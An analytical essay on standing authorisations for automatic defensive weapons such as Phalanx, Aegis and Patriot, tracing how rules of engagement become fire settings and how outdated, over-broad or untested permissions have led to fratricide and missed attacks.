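# Standing Authorisations for Automatic Defensive Weapons: The Risks of Outdated, Over-Broad and Untested Permission to Fire

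## Automatic defensive weapons and permission given in advance

Automatic defensive weapons are guns, missiles and other devices that can fire on an incoming attack without a person approving each shot. Warships have carried them since about 1980, and armies use them against rockets, ballistic missiles and, increasingly, drones. A commander still decides to use force, but does so in advance by setting what the weapon may engage, where and when. This permission to fire on anything that meets the stated conditions, without approval of each shot, is a standing authorisation.

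An incident in the Red Sea shows why anyone would want an automatic defensive weapon. On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced this and reported no injuries or damage, but did not say how close the missile came. It came within a nautical mile, according to a defence official cited in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), and the ship destroyed it with its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a warship's last layer of defence. American ships had been stopping Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, and the official would not say why this one got so close.

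In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was about four seconds from the hull. At that speed a missile crosses eight miles in 48 seconds and the last mile in six, and Schuster thought the gun's burst alone took two or three seconds. Neither Lendon nor Navy Times reports which mode the gun was in. If it was in automatic mode, in which the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator intervenes, the decision that mattered was made before the missile appeared, when somebody on the ship turned that mode on. If the gun was in a mode that needs approval, a sailor had to recognise the missile and consent to the shot within a few seconds, which an alert crew might manage but is a lot to rely on.

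Engagements with missiles and drones have since become fairly routine. Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, reported that the destroyer USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles in a single deployment. Navies seldom disclose how many such shots a person approved individually.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually classify these weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, or each target, before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If nobody supervises the weapon, or the supervisor cannot stop it, the human is out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses much the same scheme.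 The Pentagon calls a human-on-the-loop weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

These labels describe how a weapon is used at least as much as they describe the weapon itself. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it will fire unless an operator halts it. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had by then followed the system for more than 35 years. The radar and missiles are the same in both modes, so whether Patriot is an autonomous weapon depends on which mode the crew has set.

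Phalanx also has manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic modes. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which a Phalanx gun follows a passing airliner while sailors laugh and tell it "no". In a mode that requires approval, the gun can track an airliner but does not fire unless a person approves.

Some users let a weapon do much less on its own than it could. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole strike mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes from this case that a weapon is autonomous partly because somebody has chosen to let it act alone.

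Supervision also comes in degrees. A supervisor on the loop can intervene only between the moment he can see what the system will do and the last moment he can stop it. Training matters as much as the length of this interval. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if it is described differently in the manual. If he is right, a weapon can go from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" without any change to its settings.

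Officers get these categories wrong as well. In 2021 a US Army colonel who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorise engagements. Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the colonel was "simply wrong", because no US policy contained such a rule. An officer who believes that a person will always approve the shot has little reason to worry about the wording of the permission.

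### The main families of systems

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's destroyers and cruisers, and several allied navies also use it. It connects a powerful radar to the ship's missiles and guns and tracks many objects at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* says that its computers control the weapons automatically "if desired". Osborn's *Ocean Warrior Defenses* describes how the newest version, Baseline 10, combines defence against ballistic missiles with defence against aircraft and cruise missiles. One ship's settings therefore have to suit both objects falling from the edge of space and objects flying just above the sea.

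Phalanx can search for, evaluate, track and fire on targets by itself, then check whether it has killed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about twenty seconds at its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, so a mistaken burst also leaves fewer rounds for the next missile. The current version adds a camera and can engage helicopters, small boats and drones, none of which moves much like a missile.

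Patriot does the equivalent job on land, against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for an operator to handle each engagement manually. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, deals mainly with short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system saves its interceptors for those heading towards places it protects.

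Counter-drone systems are a more varied group of jammers, guns, lasers and small interceptors, often run from one control screen. Drones are difficult targets because many are small and slow. A filter that ignores slow objects to avoid firing on helicopters and light aircraft will also ignore many drones.

Most of the older systems were first built with conventional, rule-based software, in which programmers wrote down what counts as a threat. Allen points out that such software is enough for a high degree of autonomy. In machine learning, engineers instead show a program a large set of examples, and the program derives its own way of telling them apart. Its use is publicly described mostly in counter-drone systems, where it helps to distinguish drones from birds in camera or radar data. The division between rule-based and machine-learning systems is rough, because manufacturers rarely disclose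 how much machine learning contributes to the decision to fire, and the older systems also receive software updates.

The difference between written rules and trained models matters for permissions because a commander's staff can read a written rule, but can only learn how a trained model behaves by trying it on many cases. Allen adds that a model may perform worse when its surroundings change and nobody retrains it. Written rules work badly in unusual or ambiguous situations, a weakness Hawley calls brittleness.

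### How a crew decides what it is looking at

A track is a radar contact that the system follows over time. To class a track as hostile, crews and computers apply identification criteria, which are measurable features such as speed, height, course and radio reply. Very little besides a missile flies at 600 miles an hour just above the water, straight at a warship, but a track at 150 miles an hour and a few thousand feet could be an attack drone, a helicopter or a private plane.

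IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the equipment may have failed, the codes may be wrong, or the aircraft may be a civilian one without military codes.

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where, against whom and how force may be used. Air-defence commanders also set a weapons control status, which is less detailed and sets how certain identification must be before crews fire. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including tracks that nobody can identify. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Before a weapon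 operates in automatic mode, someone has to turn these rules and the control status into settings, and doctrine divides that work among several levels of command.

### Approving, authorising and switching on

Discussions of these weapons often run together three decisions that different people make at different times.

Approving a weapon type determines whether the armed forces may field it. Engineers test it, lawyers review it, and in the United States some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department had already accepted, in the 2012 version, supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided they did not select people as targets.

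A commander authorises the use of an automatic defensive weapon in an operation for a particular sea or airspace, a particular enemy and a period of time. A ship's captain or an officer at a console switches on a mode, perhaps minutes before the shot. A gun can be fully approved as a type and sail on an operation whose rules allow it to fire, but remain in manual mode because the captain prefers it.

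A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons from autumn 2026 orders faster reviews, with legal reviews generally finished within ten days. It does not change existing policy on the weapons' operational use, according to the official release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. (*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.) A base could therefore receive a newly approved weapon within weeks without gaining any new permission to fire it.

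### Three faults and two errors

Anyone who grants a standing authorisation is predicting that the things that later meet its conditions will be the things they had in mind. This prediction can be wrong in several ways.

An authorisation is outdated when its assumptions about threat, friendly traffic, place, software or law no longer hold. Patriot's automatic mode is an example involving software. An engineer told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded airspace. Even a recent authorisation can be outdated within a day, for example when a ship moves from mid-ocean into a busy strait.

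An authorisation is over-broad if things the commander did not mean to attack also meet its conditions. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun set to engage automatically. The battleship USS Missouri, expecting an Iraqi missile, released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material. The gun locked on to the chaff and its rounds struck the Missouri (The War Zone, *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*), but nobody was hurt.

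An untested authorisation is one whose settings were never tried under conditions like those of its use. In the 2003 Iraq war, after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check targets again before firing. They made this change mid-campaign, presumably with little chance to rehearse it. When an officer then ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, a battery fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

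The three faults overlap, and a good trial might have exposed the Jarrett's problem too. They can also produce two opposite errors. One is firing at the wrong target, whether a friend, a civilian or a false radar track. This can happen without automatic mode. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified American jets, shot one down and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

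The other error is failing to fire at a real attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi warplane hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported that, according to her captain, Glenn Brindel, the ship's Phalanx was normally in manual and the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew put it on standby about a minute earlier. Brindel reasonably did not want the gun to fire on friendly ships and aircraft in a crowded gulf, so he kept it in manual. An industry source disputed the need for manual mode in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, saying that crews could program the gun to look only for objects as fast as a rocket. If the system was malfunctioning, as that headline suggests, it might have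 missed the attack in any mode.

If the source was right, narrower criteria could have protected both the Stark and her neighbours. Simply withdrawing permission does not protect both. After the F-18 was lost in 2003, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request and receive approval. Hawley judges that the order took Patriot out of the fight, though Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for it to intercept.

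## How doctrine and manuals build a standing authorisation

The US Air Force could take Patriot out of the 2003 war with a single order because a crew's permission to fire depends on decisions at several levels above it. A government first decides that its forces may defend a place. Officers then turn that decision into narrower instructions, ending with a set of numbers that a computer can compare with a radar track and a switch that a soldier or sailor sets. Armed forces don't publish the whole chain of instructions for weapons in service, so researchers have to piece it together from directives, manuals, teaching notes and declassified papers.

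### From the mandate to the switch

The mandate might be a country's right of self-defence, a United Nations resolution or an agreement with the state that hosts the troops. It limits what the troops may protect and where. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. How much the directive restrains a particular gun depends mostly on what those laws and rules allow.

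The unclassified part of the US standing rules of engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, gives several grounds for firing. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and imminent need not mean immediate. Senior authorities can also declare a whole force hostile, after which units may attack its members as soon as they identify them, whatever those members are doing.

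Hostile intent is the hardest of these to delegate to a machine. Suppose an enemy attack aircraft is almost within missile range of a ship and switches its radar from searching to tracking a single target. A ship's officer may reasonably conclude that a launch is coming and shoot first. To give a weapon the same permission, someone has to decide beforehand that this radar change at this range counts as hostile intent. The officer can also consider a radio call, a ceasefire announced an hour ago or a feeling that something is off, while the weapon's rule covers only what its author thought to include.

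Planners outside the United States often start from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo *Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2009). It lists numbered rules to choose from, many with blanks for the area, the target or the approving authority. Two forces can therefore adopt the same rule but grant very different permissions if one fills in the blanks more broadly.

Air-defence commanders then set the weapons control status (free, tight or hold), which they can change at short notice. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides that draws on an Army field manual, reports that the Patriot crew's status panel shows weapon control alongside the defence condition and attack warnings. The crew's map display also marks weapon control areas, so a crew has to know where a track is as well as what it is.

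"Tight" permits fire at hostile tracks, but the computer needs a definition of "hostile" based on things it can measure. An air-defence officer sets these identification criteria, and an operator enters them, selects a mode and sets limits on area, time and ammunition. Area limits keep fire away from villages, air lanes and neighbouring ships. A time limit forces somebody to review the permission. A limit on shots restricts the harm a mistake can do, though it can also stop the gun from firing halfway through a raid.

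Different people carry out these steps, on different timetables. A lawyer can revise the rules of engagement in an afternoon, but the numbers in the computer stay the same until somebody works out which ones the revision affects and updates them.

The Pentagon's directive also requires that a system show trained operators its status and give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Somebody still has to decide who watches the system and how much senior commanders know while it is firing. *Fighting Doctrine*, a set of US Navy teaching notes, tells the crews of surface ships to take the initiative and inform superiors of the results. It says the emphasis used to be on keeping superiors informed along the way. If crews follow this guidance, probably only people aboard the ship can stop a mistaken engagement.

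Finally, an authorisation needs to state when it ends. It might lapse at a fixed hour, when a commander withdraws it, or when something it relies on, such as the IFF equipment, fails. This is easy to neglect because a gun left in automatic mode after its authorisation has lapsed looks the same as one that is still authorised.

### The rules that crews enter into Aegis

An Aegis ship's radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A crew cannot assess that many one by one, so Aegis crews give the computer rules, called doctrine statements.

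The term "doctrine statement" can be confusing because "doctrine" also has a broader meaning. In the *Fighting Doctrine* notes, it means all the manuals on how to fight the ship, as distinct from the ship's battle orders. A doctrine statement is a single rule of the form "if a track meets these conditions, then do this", which the crew can prepare in advance and activate when needed.

An invented statement might read, "If a track has no friendly identity, flies faster than 500 knots, stays below 200 feet and is closing on the ship from within 15 nautical miles, engage it." A missile at 500 knots would take 108 seconds to cover that distance. The rule is narrow. It excludes airliners and helicopters, which do not fly like that, but it also excludes every propeller-driven drone. To catch those drones, the crew could lower the speed to 80 knots and raise the ceiling to 5,000 feet, but these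 two changes would also permit the ship to fire on much of the region's light aviation.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how Aegis crews can choose how much of an engagement to automate. In most settings, the computer prepares the shot but a person must act before a missile launches. In the Auto-Special setting, the ship fires on tracks that meet the active statement unless a person intervenes. Scharre also describes a physical key, the fire inhibit switch, which disables the weapons whatever command the computer has issued. Because the switch stops all firing, it is a poor way to stop one mistaken shot during a real attack, when it would also block the correct ones.

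Statements can also interact. For example, one might label any aircraft outside the civil air lanes with no IFF reply as "assumed hostile", and another might have the system engage anything "assumed hostile" within ten miles. The officer who wrote the first may have wanted only to direct the crew's attention, and the officer who wrote the second may have supposed that somebody had already checked the label. The system would then engage an airliner with a broken transponder that detoured around a thunderstorm and came within ten miles, although neither officer meant to shoot at airliners. A reviewer who read the statements separately could easily miss this.

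The Navy expects the people who write such rules to know the machine's limits. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ships' combat-system manuals, does not name Aegis but covers the same practice, in which crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The manuals must include material for officers developing a ship's doctrine and cover what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. That should help an officer avoid writing doctrine that the system can't carry out. It helps less with the traffic in a particular strait on a particular day, which a manual written ashore cannot describe.

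### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot crew has fewer choices than an Aegis crew, which can narrow a permission by rewriting a statement. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence the computer's decisions once it is running. A crew that doesn't trust the automatic mode can do little except leave it or intervene elsewhere in the system, as commanders did in 2003 when they put the launchers on standby.

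In broad terms, in semi-automatic mode the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, and a tactical control officer checks the identification and decides whether to engage. An assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile. Above them, a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority outside the unit grants permission to engage. In automatic mode, the crew can only halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight.

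Bertuccelli estimated that detection takes roughly 20 seconds, verifying the track takes the officer 10 to 60, and selecting a launcher and loading the missile with data takes 20, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. He put the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. On these figures, a person could approve a shot at a single ballistic missile in time.

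Hawley nevertheless judges that such engagements are too complex and too short for people to take part directly. This view and Bertuccelli's numbers can be at least partly reconciled. A person can approve a shot with one press of a button, and in either mode a computer calculates where the two fast objects will meet. But several missiles arriving together would quickly use up the spare minutes. Bertuccelli's numbers are a student's estimates from open sources, so they can't establish how many missiles would be too many.

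Crews can also confine automatic fire to ballistic missiles, as the batteries involved in the F-18 loss had done. This restriction is sensible in principle because aircraft carrying people do not follow ballistic paths, but it depends on the computer to identify ballistic missiles correctly. If the computer misclassifies a track as a ballistic missile, the permission to fire covers that track too.

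According to Hawley, Patriot had an automatic mode because it was already available from Safeguard, the older anti-missile system, and might have been useful in some Cold War situations.

### A president's permission in 1956

To find a standing authorisation whose text and history are at least partly public, one has to go back to the Eisenhower administration's authorisation for nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States built rockets and missiles with small nuclear warheads to destroy Soviet bombers, and by 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of its nuclear arsenal. Crews fired them, so no machine chose targets, but the permission worked much like the ones above, in that a distant authority agreed in advance to force that others would use in a hurry.

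In February 1955, a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, reported that once radar had detected bombers, there might not be time to reach the President and still react (National Security Archive, *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*, 2010). The panel therefore wanted the military to have advance authority for "instant use". The administration's basic security policy of the following year, reproduced in Wellerstein's *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (2020), reserved any such advance authorisation to the President.

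Eisenhower approved a standing authorisation on 18 April 1956, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a top-secret analysis by Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. (The Joint Chiefs gave the date as 19 April.) The authorisation permitted nuclear weapons only for defence against air attack, and only under specified conditions, which Lay's summary does not list. It covered the United States, its territories and possessions, and the coastal air defence identification zones, which are belts of offshore airspace where aircraft must identify themselves. Censors have removed another item from this list of areas.

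In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs traced the authority for air defence to a 1952 policy statement on intercepting hostile aircraft and to the 1956 authorisation. They added that revised engagement instructions of December 1956 had put the authorisation into effect. An officer in a command post would have worked from those instructions, not from the more general document the President had signed.

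Permissions also tend to get simpler as people repeat them. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, told *U.S. News and World Report* that the President had approved the use of "any weapon at our disposal" against a hostile aircraft in the system. He added that his staff would probably be on the phone to people when the weapon went off. He may have been simplifying for a magazine, but he left out the conditions and the areas, and an officer who had only his version would have thought the permission much broader than the one Lay described.

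In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation that also covered attacks from the sea and attacks on US forces abroad. It could not take effect until the Defense Department had drafted instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the President had approved them. Lay reviewed a draft in 1958, and his questions are worth asking of almost any standing authorisation.

One of Lay's questions was whether the draft's wording was out of date. It referred to places "within effective enemy striking range" of the United States, and Lay asked whether the phrase still had any real meaning now that there were long-range ballistic missiles. The problem arose because Soviet engineers had extended the striking range, not because of a drafting error.

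Lay's other questions were about the draft's breadth. It allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft engaged in an attack belonged to the Soviet or Chinese bloc. Lay wondered whether a Middle Eastern country's forces might be responsible, in which case the United States could have responded to a regional incident by using nuclear weapons against the wrong country. The draft also permitted strikes on all elements of an attacking force, including those inside bloc territory. Lay noted that, with long-range weapons, this could amount to retaliation. An earlier text had required the consent of the country whose territory was involved, but the draft referred only to applicable agreements, "if any".

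Eisenhower shared some of these worries. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he had officials tighten the wording so that no commander would assume the authority through accident or misinformation. He also asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the text the same way. Under the final instructions, the authority lasted only until it was possible to communicate with the President or whoever was acting in his place, a limit that many later permissions could use.

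Permission to fire was tighter for some targets than for others. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, described the arrangement in a summary that the National Security Archive has published. Senior commanders could fire without consulting the President only at threatening military targets, such as incoming bombers, high in the atmosphere or on the high seas. For most other uses they had to make every effort to reach him first. This seems a sound principle, because permission was widest where there was least time to ask and where a mistake would do the least harm to people on the ground.

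The weapons themselves were introduced less carefully. The Air Force declared its nuclear rocket, the Genie, operational on 1 January 1957, more than six months before a crew first fired and detonated a complete one. Eisenhower called off a similar trial of the Army's Nike-Hercules missile in 1958 after diplomats raised concerns about neighbouring countries. When the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962, the air defence plans did not allow for bombers arriving from the south. Senior defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons, and did not realise how far the plans their forces would follow depended on nuclear ones.

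### Secrecy and practice

Present-day permissions are much harder to inspect. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, holds an official history of its predecessor for July 1956 to June 1957, with several pages on rules of engagement. Reviewers who declassified most of the history in 1998 kept those pages secret because they related to military plans or operations. A further review led to their public release in 2005, 48 years after the period covered, because the "systems and procedures" were "no longer valid".

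A published manual cannot show which speed thresholds or firing sectors are currently set in a ship's computer, whether the crew follows the manual, or how often a tired watch leaves a temporary setting in place. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators had gradually moved from active control to passive supervision. They want states to disclose how they actually operate these systems. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use such systems, and the doctrine of most of them is less accessible than that of the United States.

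Writers also disagree about how much the paperwork matters. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that Pentagon policy covers how to develop autonomous weapons but has little on when, where and how commanders should use them. He proposes to fill the gap with trained staffs, rules on who may authorise use, mission-specific restrictions worked through on a checklist, and investigations when something goes wrong. In his view a human is always in the loop, because humans design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it. He also warns against keeping the authority to release these weapons at too high a level, which is roughly what the Air Force did with Patriot.

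The checklist is a good idea. Deveraux's claim about the loop proves less than he wants it to, since by his standard a minefield has a human in the loop, and he does count mines among his precedents. Bode and Watts think the decisive moment comes when the weapon is used, and that control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system picks targets, knows the situation and can question the machine's choice. An operator with four seconds can't do much of this, however good the paperwork is. But the paperwork still needs to be specific, because when only a few seconds are available it contains almost everything that protects an airliner.

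### A worked example

The record below is invented. It is for a gun that protects a coastal base in an allied country against attack drones. A civil airfield lies 12 kilometres to the north.

| Field | Entry | Owner | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Defence of the base under the agreement with the host state | Defence ministry and its lawyers | Ages if the host amends the agreement |
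| Expected threat | Propeller-driven attack drones at 120–200 km/h, below 600 m, from the sea | Intelligence officer | Ages when the enemy changes engine or route |
| Rules of engagement | No force declared hostile; an uncleared drone flying at the base shows hostile intent | Theatre commander | Too wide: a lost survey drone also qualifies |
| Weapons control status | Tight; automatic fire only during an attack warning | Regional air-defence commander | Ages in hours; too wide if the warning stays on all week |
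| Identification criteria | Speed and height as above; heading within 20° of the base for 5 seconds; no friendly IFF reply; no matching flight plan; camera software labels it a fixed-wing drone | Base air-defence officer | Too wide if the camera software mislabels light aircraft |
| Exclusions | Helicopter corridor south of the runway; any track the tower marks friendly | Air-traffic officer | Ages when the corridor moves |
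| Settings and mode | Automatic; settings file 17; software version 4.2 | Gun detachment commander | Ages with every software update |
| Area | Bearings 040° to 130°; range 400 to 2,000 m; barrel at least 5° above horizontal | Base commander | Too wide if the fishing fleet moves under the line of fire |
| Time | 18:00 to 06:00 nightly, from 10 June to 17 June | Base commander | Ages if commanders renew it from habit |
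| Shots | Two 20-round bursts per track; 200 rounds before fresh approval | Base commander | Too few for a large raid |
| Supervision | One trained operator with a stop switch and no other duty; the screen flags eligible tracks at 3,000 m | Gun detachment commander | Fails if the operator also answers the phone |
| Suspension | Each shot needs approval if the IFF, camera or tower link fails, the software changes, or the gun fires at anything but a drone | Operator, at once | Too wide if the list omits a likely fault |
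| End and report | Lapses at 06:00 on 17 June or on the base commander's order; report each firing within 10 minutes | Base commander | Fails if the order does not reach the night crew |

Somebody reading down the table might find every entry reasonable. The trouble appears when one puts them together.

A student pilot from the civil airfield might fly in over the sea at 180 km/h and 500 metres on a summer evening, without having filed a flight plan. The aircraft would meet four of the five criteria: its speed and height are in range, it is heading for the base, and it has no military IFF. Only the camera label would still count against firing. Somebody in the control tower might also mark the track as friendly, if they are looking. A commander who felt safe because there were five criteria would be relying on one piece of software and an air-traffic officer.

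The same record can also keep the gun from stopping a real attack. The barrel's 5° lower limit keeps stray rounds away from boats, but seen from a gun at ground level, a drone flying at 50 metres stays below that angle until it is about 570 metres away. The gun cannot fire inside 400 metres, so it has about three seconds to fire at a drone travelling at 200 km/h. The ammunition limit also restricts the gun. Two bursts at each track use 40 rounds, so 200 rounds are enough for five drones, and the gun cannot fire at a sixth until someone reaches the base commander.

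Then suppose that on the third day the intelligence officer learns that the enemy has a drone that flies at 300 km/h. The gun will not engage it, because the criteria stop at 200. The intelligence officer owns the threat estimate, the air-defence officer owns the criteria and the detachment commander owns the settings file, so all three have to act before the gun will engage the new drone. Raising the limit also makes the operator's job harder. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes 18 seconds to get from the point where the screen flags it to the point where the gun may open fire, but one flying at 300 km/h takes only 12. More civil aircraft also fall inside the wider speed range.

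The suspension rule should not shut the gun down whenever it loses the link to the tower, because an attacker with a jammer could then switch it off from outside the fence. Under the record, the gun instead goes back to needing an operator's approval for each shot. This keeps the gun available, but it assumes that the operator can identify a drone at night, without the tower's help, while someone is jamming the radio.

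## What theory predicts about time, base rates and ageing permissions

The operator of that invented gun had 18 seconds to stop it before it could open fire on a slow drone. A ship's crew may have less time against a missile skimming the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. Lack of time is the usual argument for letting a weapon fire without waiting for an operator's approval, and simple geometry shows to what extent that argument holds.

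### How much time a crew has

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile below the radar horizon. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, gives the standard formula for the distance at which the missile comes into view: d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂), where d is the distance in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. The formula treats the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is because air bends radar beams slightly downwards.

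A radar antenna 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from no more than about 25 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 84 seconds, and one at 900 metres a second covers it in 28. A taller mast helps only a little, since raising the antenna to 30 metres extends the range to about 32 km, which adds 22 seconds of warning against the slower missile and seven against the faster one.

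The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. A radar needs a few looks to turn a blip into a track, and an antenna that rotates ten times a minute looks in any one direction only every six seconds. A slower antenna keeps its beam on each target for longer and so detects at greater range, according to the training text *Antenna Height And Speed*, but the crew then waits longer between looks. Electronically steered radars, such as the one on Aegis ships, largely avoid this trade-off. Once the radar has a track, a person or the system has to classify it, and the interceptor needs time to reach the target.

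Navies rarely publish how long these steps take, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the radar needs five seconds to establish a track and the computer needs five more to classify it. The interceptor averages 900 metres a second and has to meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. After seeing the classification, the crew has about 52 seconds to launch against the slower missile and about seven against the faster one.

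If the crew wants time to see the first interceptor miss, take five seconds to confirm it and fire another, the 52 seconds shrink to about 38. Against the faster missile, the crew would have to launch the first interceptor about four seconds before the missile came over the horizon, so it would have to fire two at once instead. That would also double the number of interceptors fired at a friendly aircraft if the classification were wrong.

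These intervals are the most time that a supervisor could have to intervene. A weapon in automatic mode that fires as soon as it has classified the track leaves no time, unless its designers build in a delay. A 20-second delay is practical when 52 seconds are available, but when only seven are available, any delay long enough to be useful loses the chance to fire. The strongest argument for advance permission is that, against a fast, low missile, somebody has to make most of the decision before the missile is detected.

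The case is strongest for a ship alone with only its own radar. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres has a line of sight to the same missile from about 235 km, a distance the slower missile takes 13 minutes to cover. This is an upper limit because most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small objects that far away, according to RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*. Other ships and aircraft can also reduce the number of attackers before they reach the ship. Farris, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that these outer defences reduce jamming, so radars detect the attack earlier, and spread the attackers out, so fewer arrive together.

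The time argument for automatic fire is weaker still against drones. A drone flying at 180 km/h and an altitude of 100 metres comes above the ship's horizon 57 km away, 19 minutes before it arrives. The radar may not detect something so small until it is 5 km away, but that still leaves 100 seconds. A crew that needs ten seconds to approve each shot would use all of that time on ten drones arriving together. The time argument therefore supports automatic fire against large drone raids, but gives little support for it against a single drone.

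A person can sometimes approve each shot even when warning is short. The US Army's C-RAM guns protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, which arrive very quickly. Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the system will not fire into a zone around each friendly aircraft, and that an operator still confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar shell. Scharre considers this combination close to ideal, but accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

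Apart from speed, another argument for deciding early is that it may reduce harm to civilians. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reports that from 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan assessed more of the risks to civilians during planning, for example by studying what normal life around a target looked like. Civilian casualties fell, apparently without making the missions less effective. People still made the final decisions there, so this is better evidence for careful preparation than for automatic fire.

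### The same rule in a busier sky

Suppose a rule matches all ten missiles that arrive in a given period and also, by mistake, one friendly flight in 10,000. If 400 friendly flights pass in that period, the weapon makes ten correct engagements and an average of 0.04 wrong ones, so about 0.4% of its engagements are against friendly aircraft. If 40,000 pass, it makes an average of four wrong engagements, and the share rises to about 29%.

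The base rate, which is the proportion of friends to enemies among the things the weapon detects, has changed, while the rule, the radar and the software have not. A technician who retested the weapon would still find an error rate of one in 10,000, so a commander can discover the change only by counting aircraft. This is the simplest way for an authorisation to become outdated. The example is not extreme, since Patriot crews in 2003 saw nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 allied sorties in a month, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

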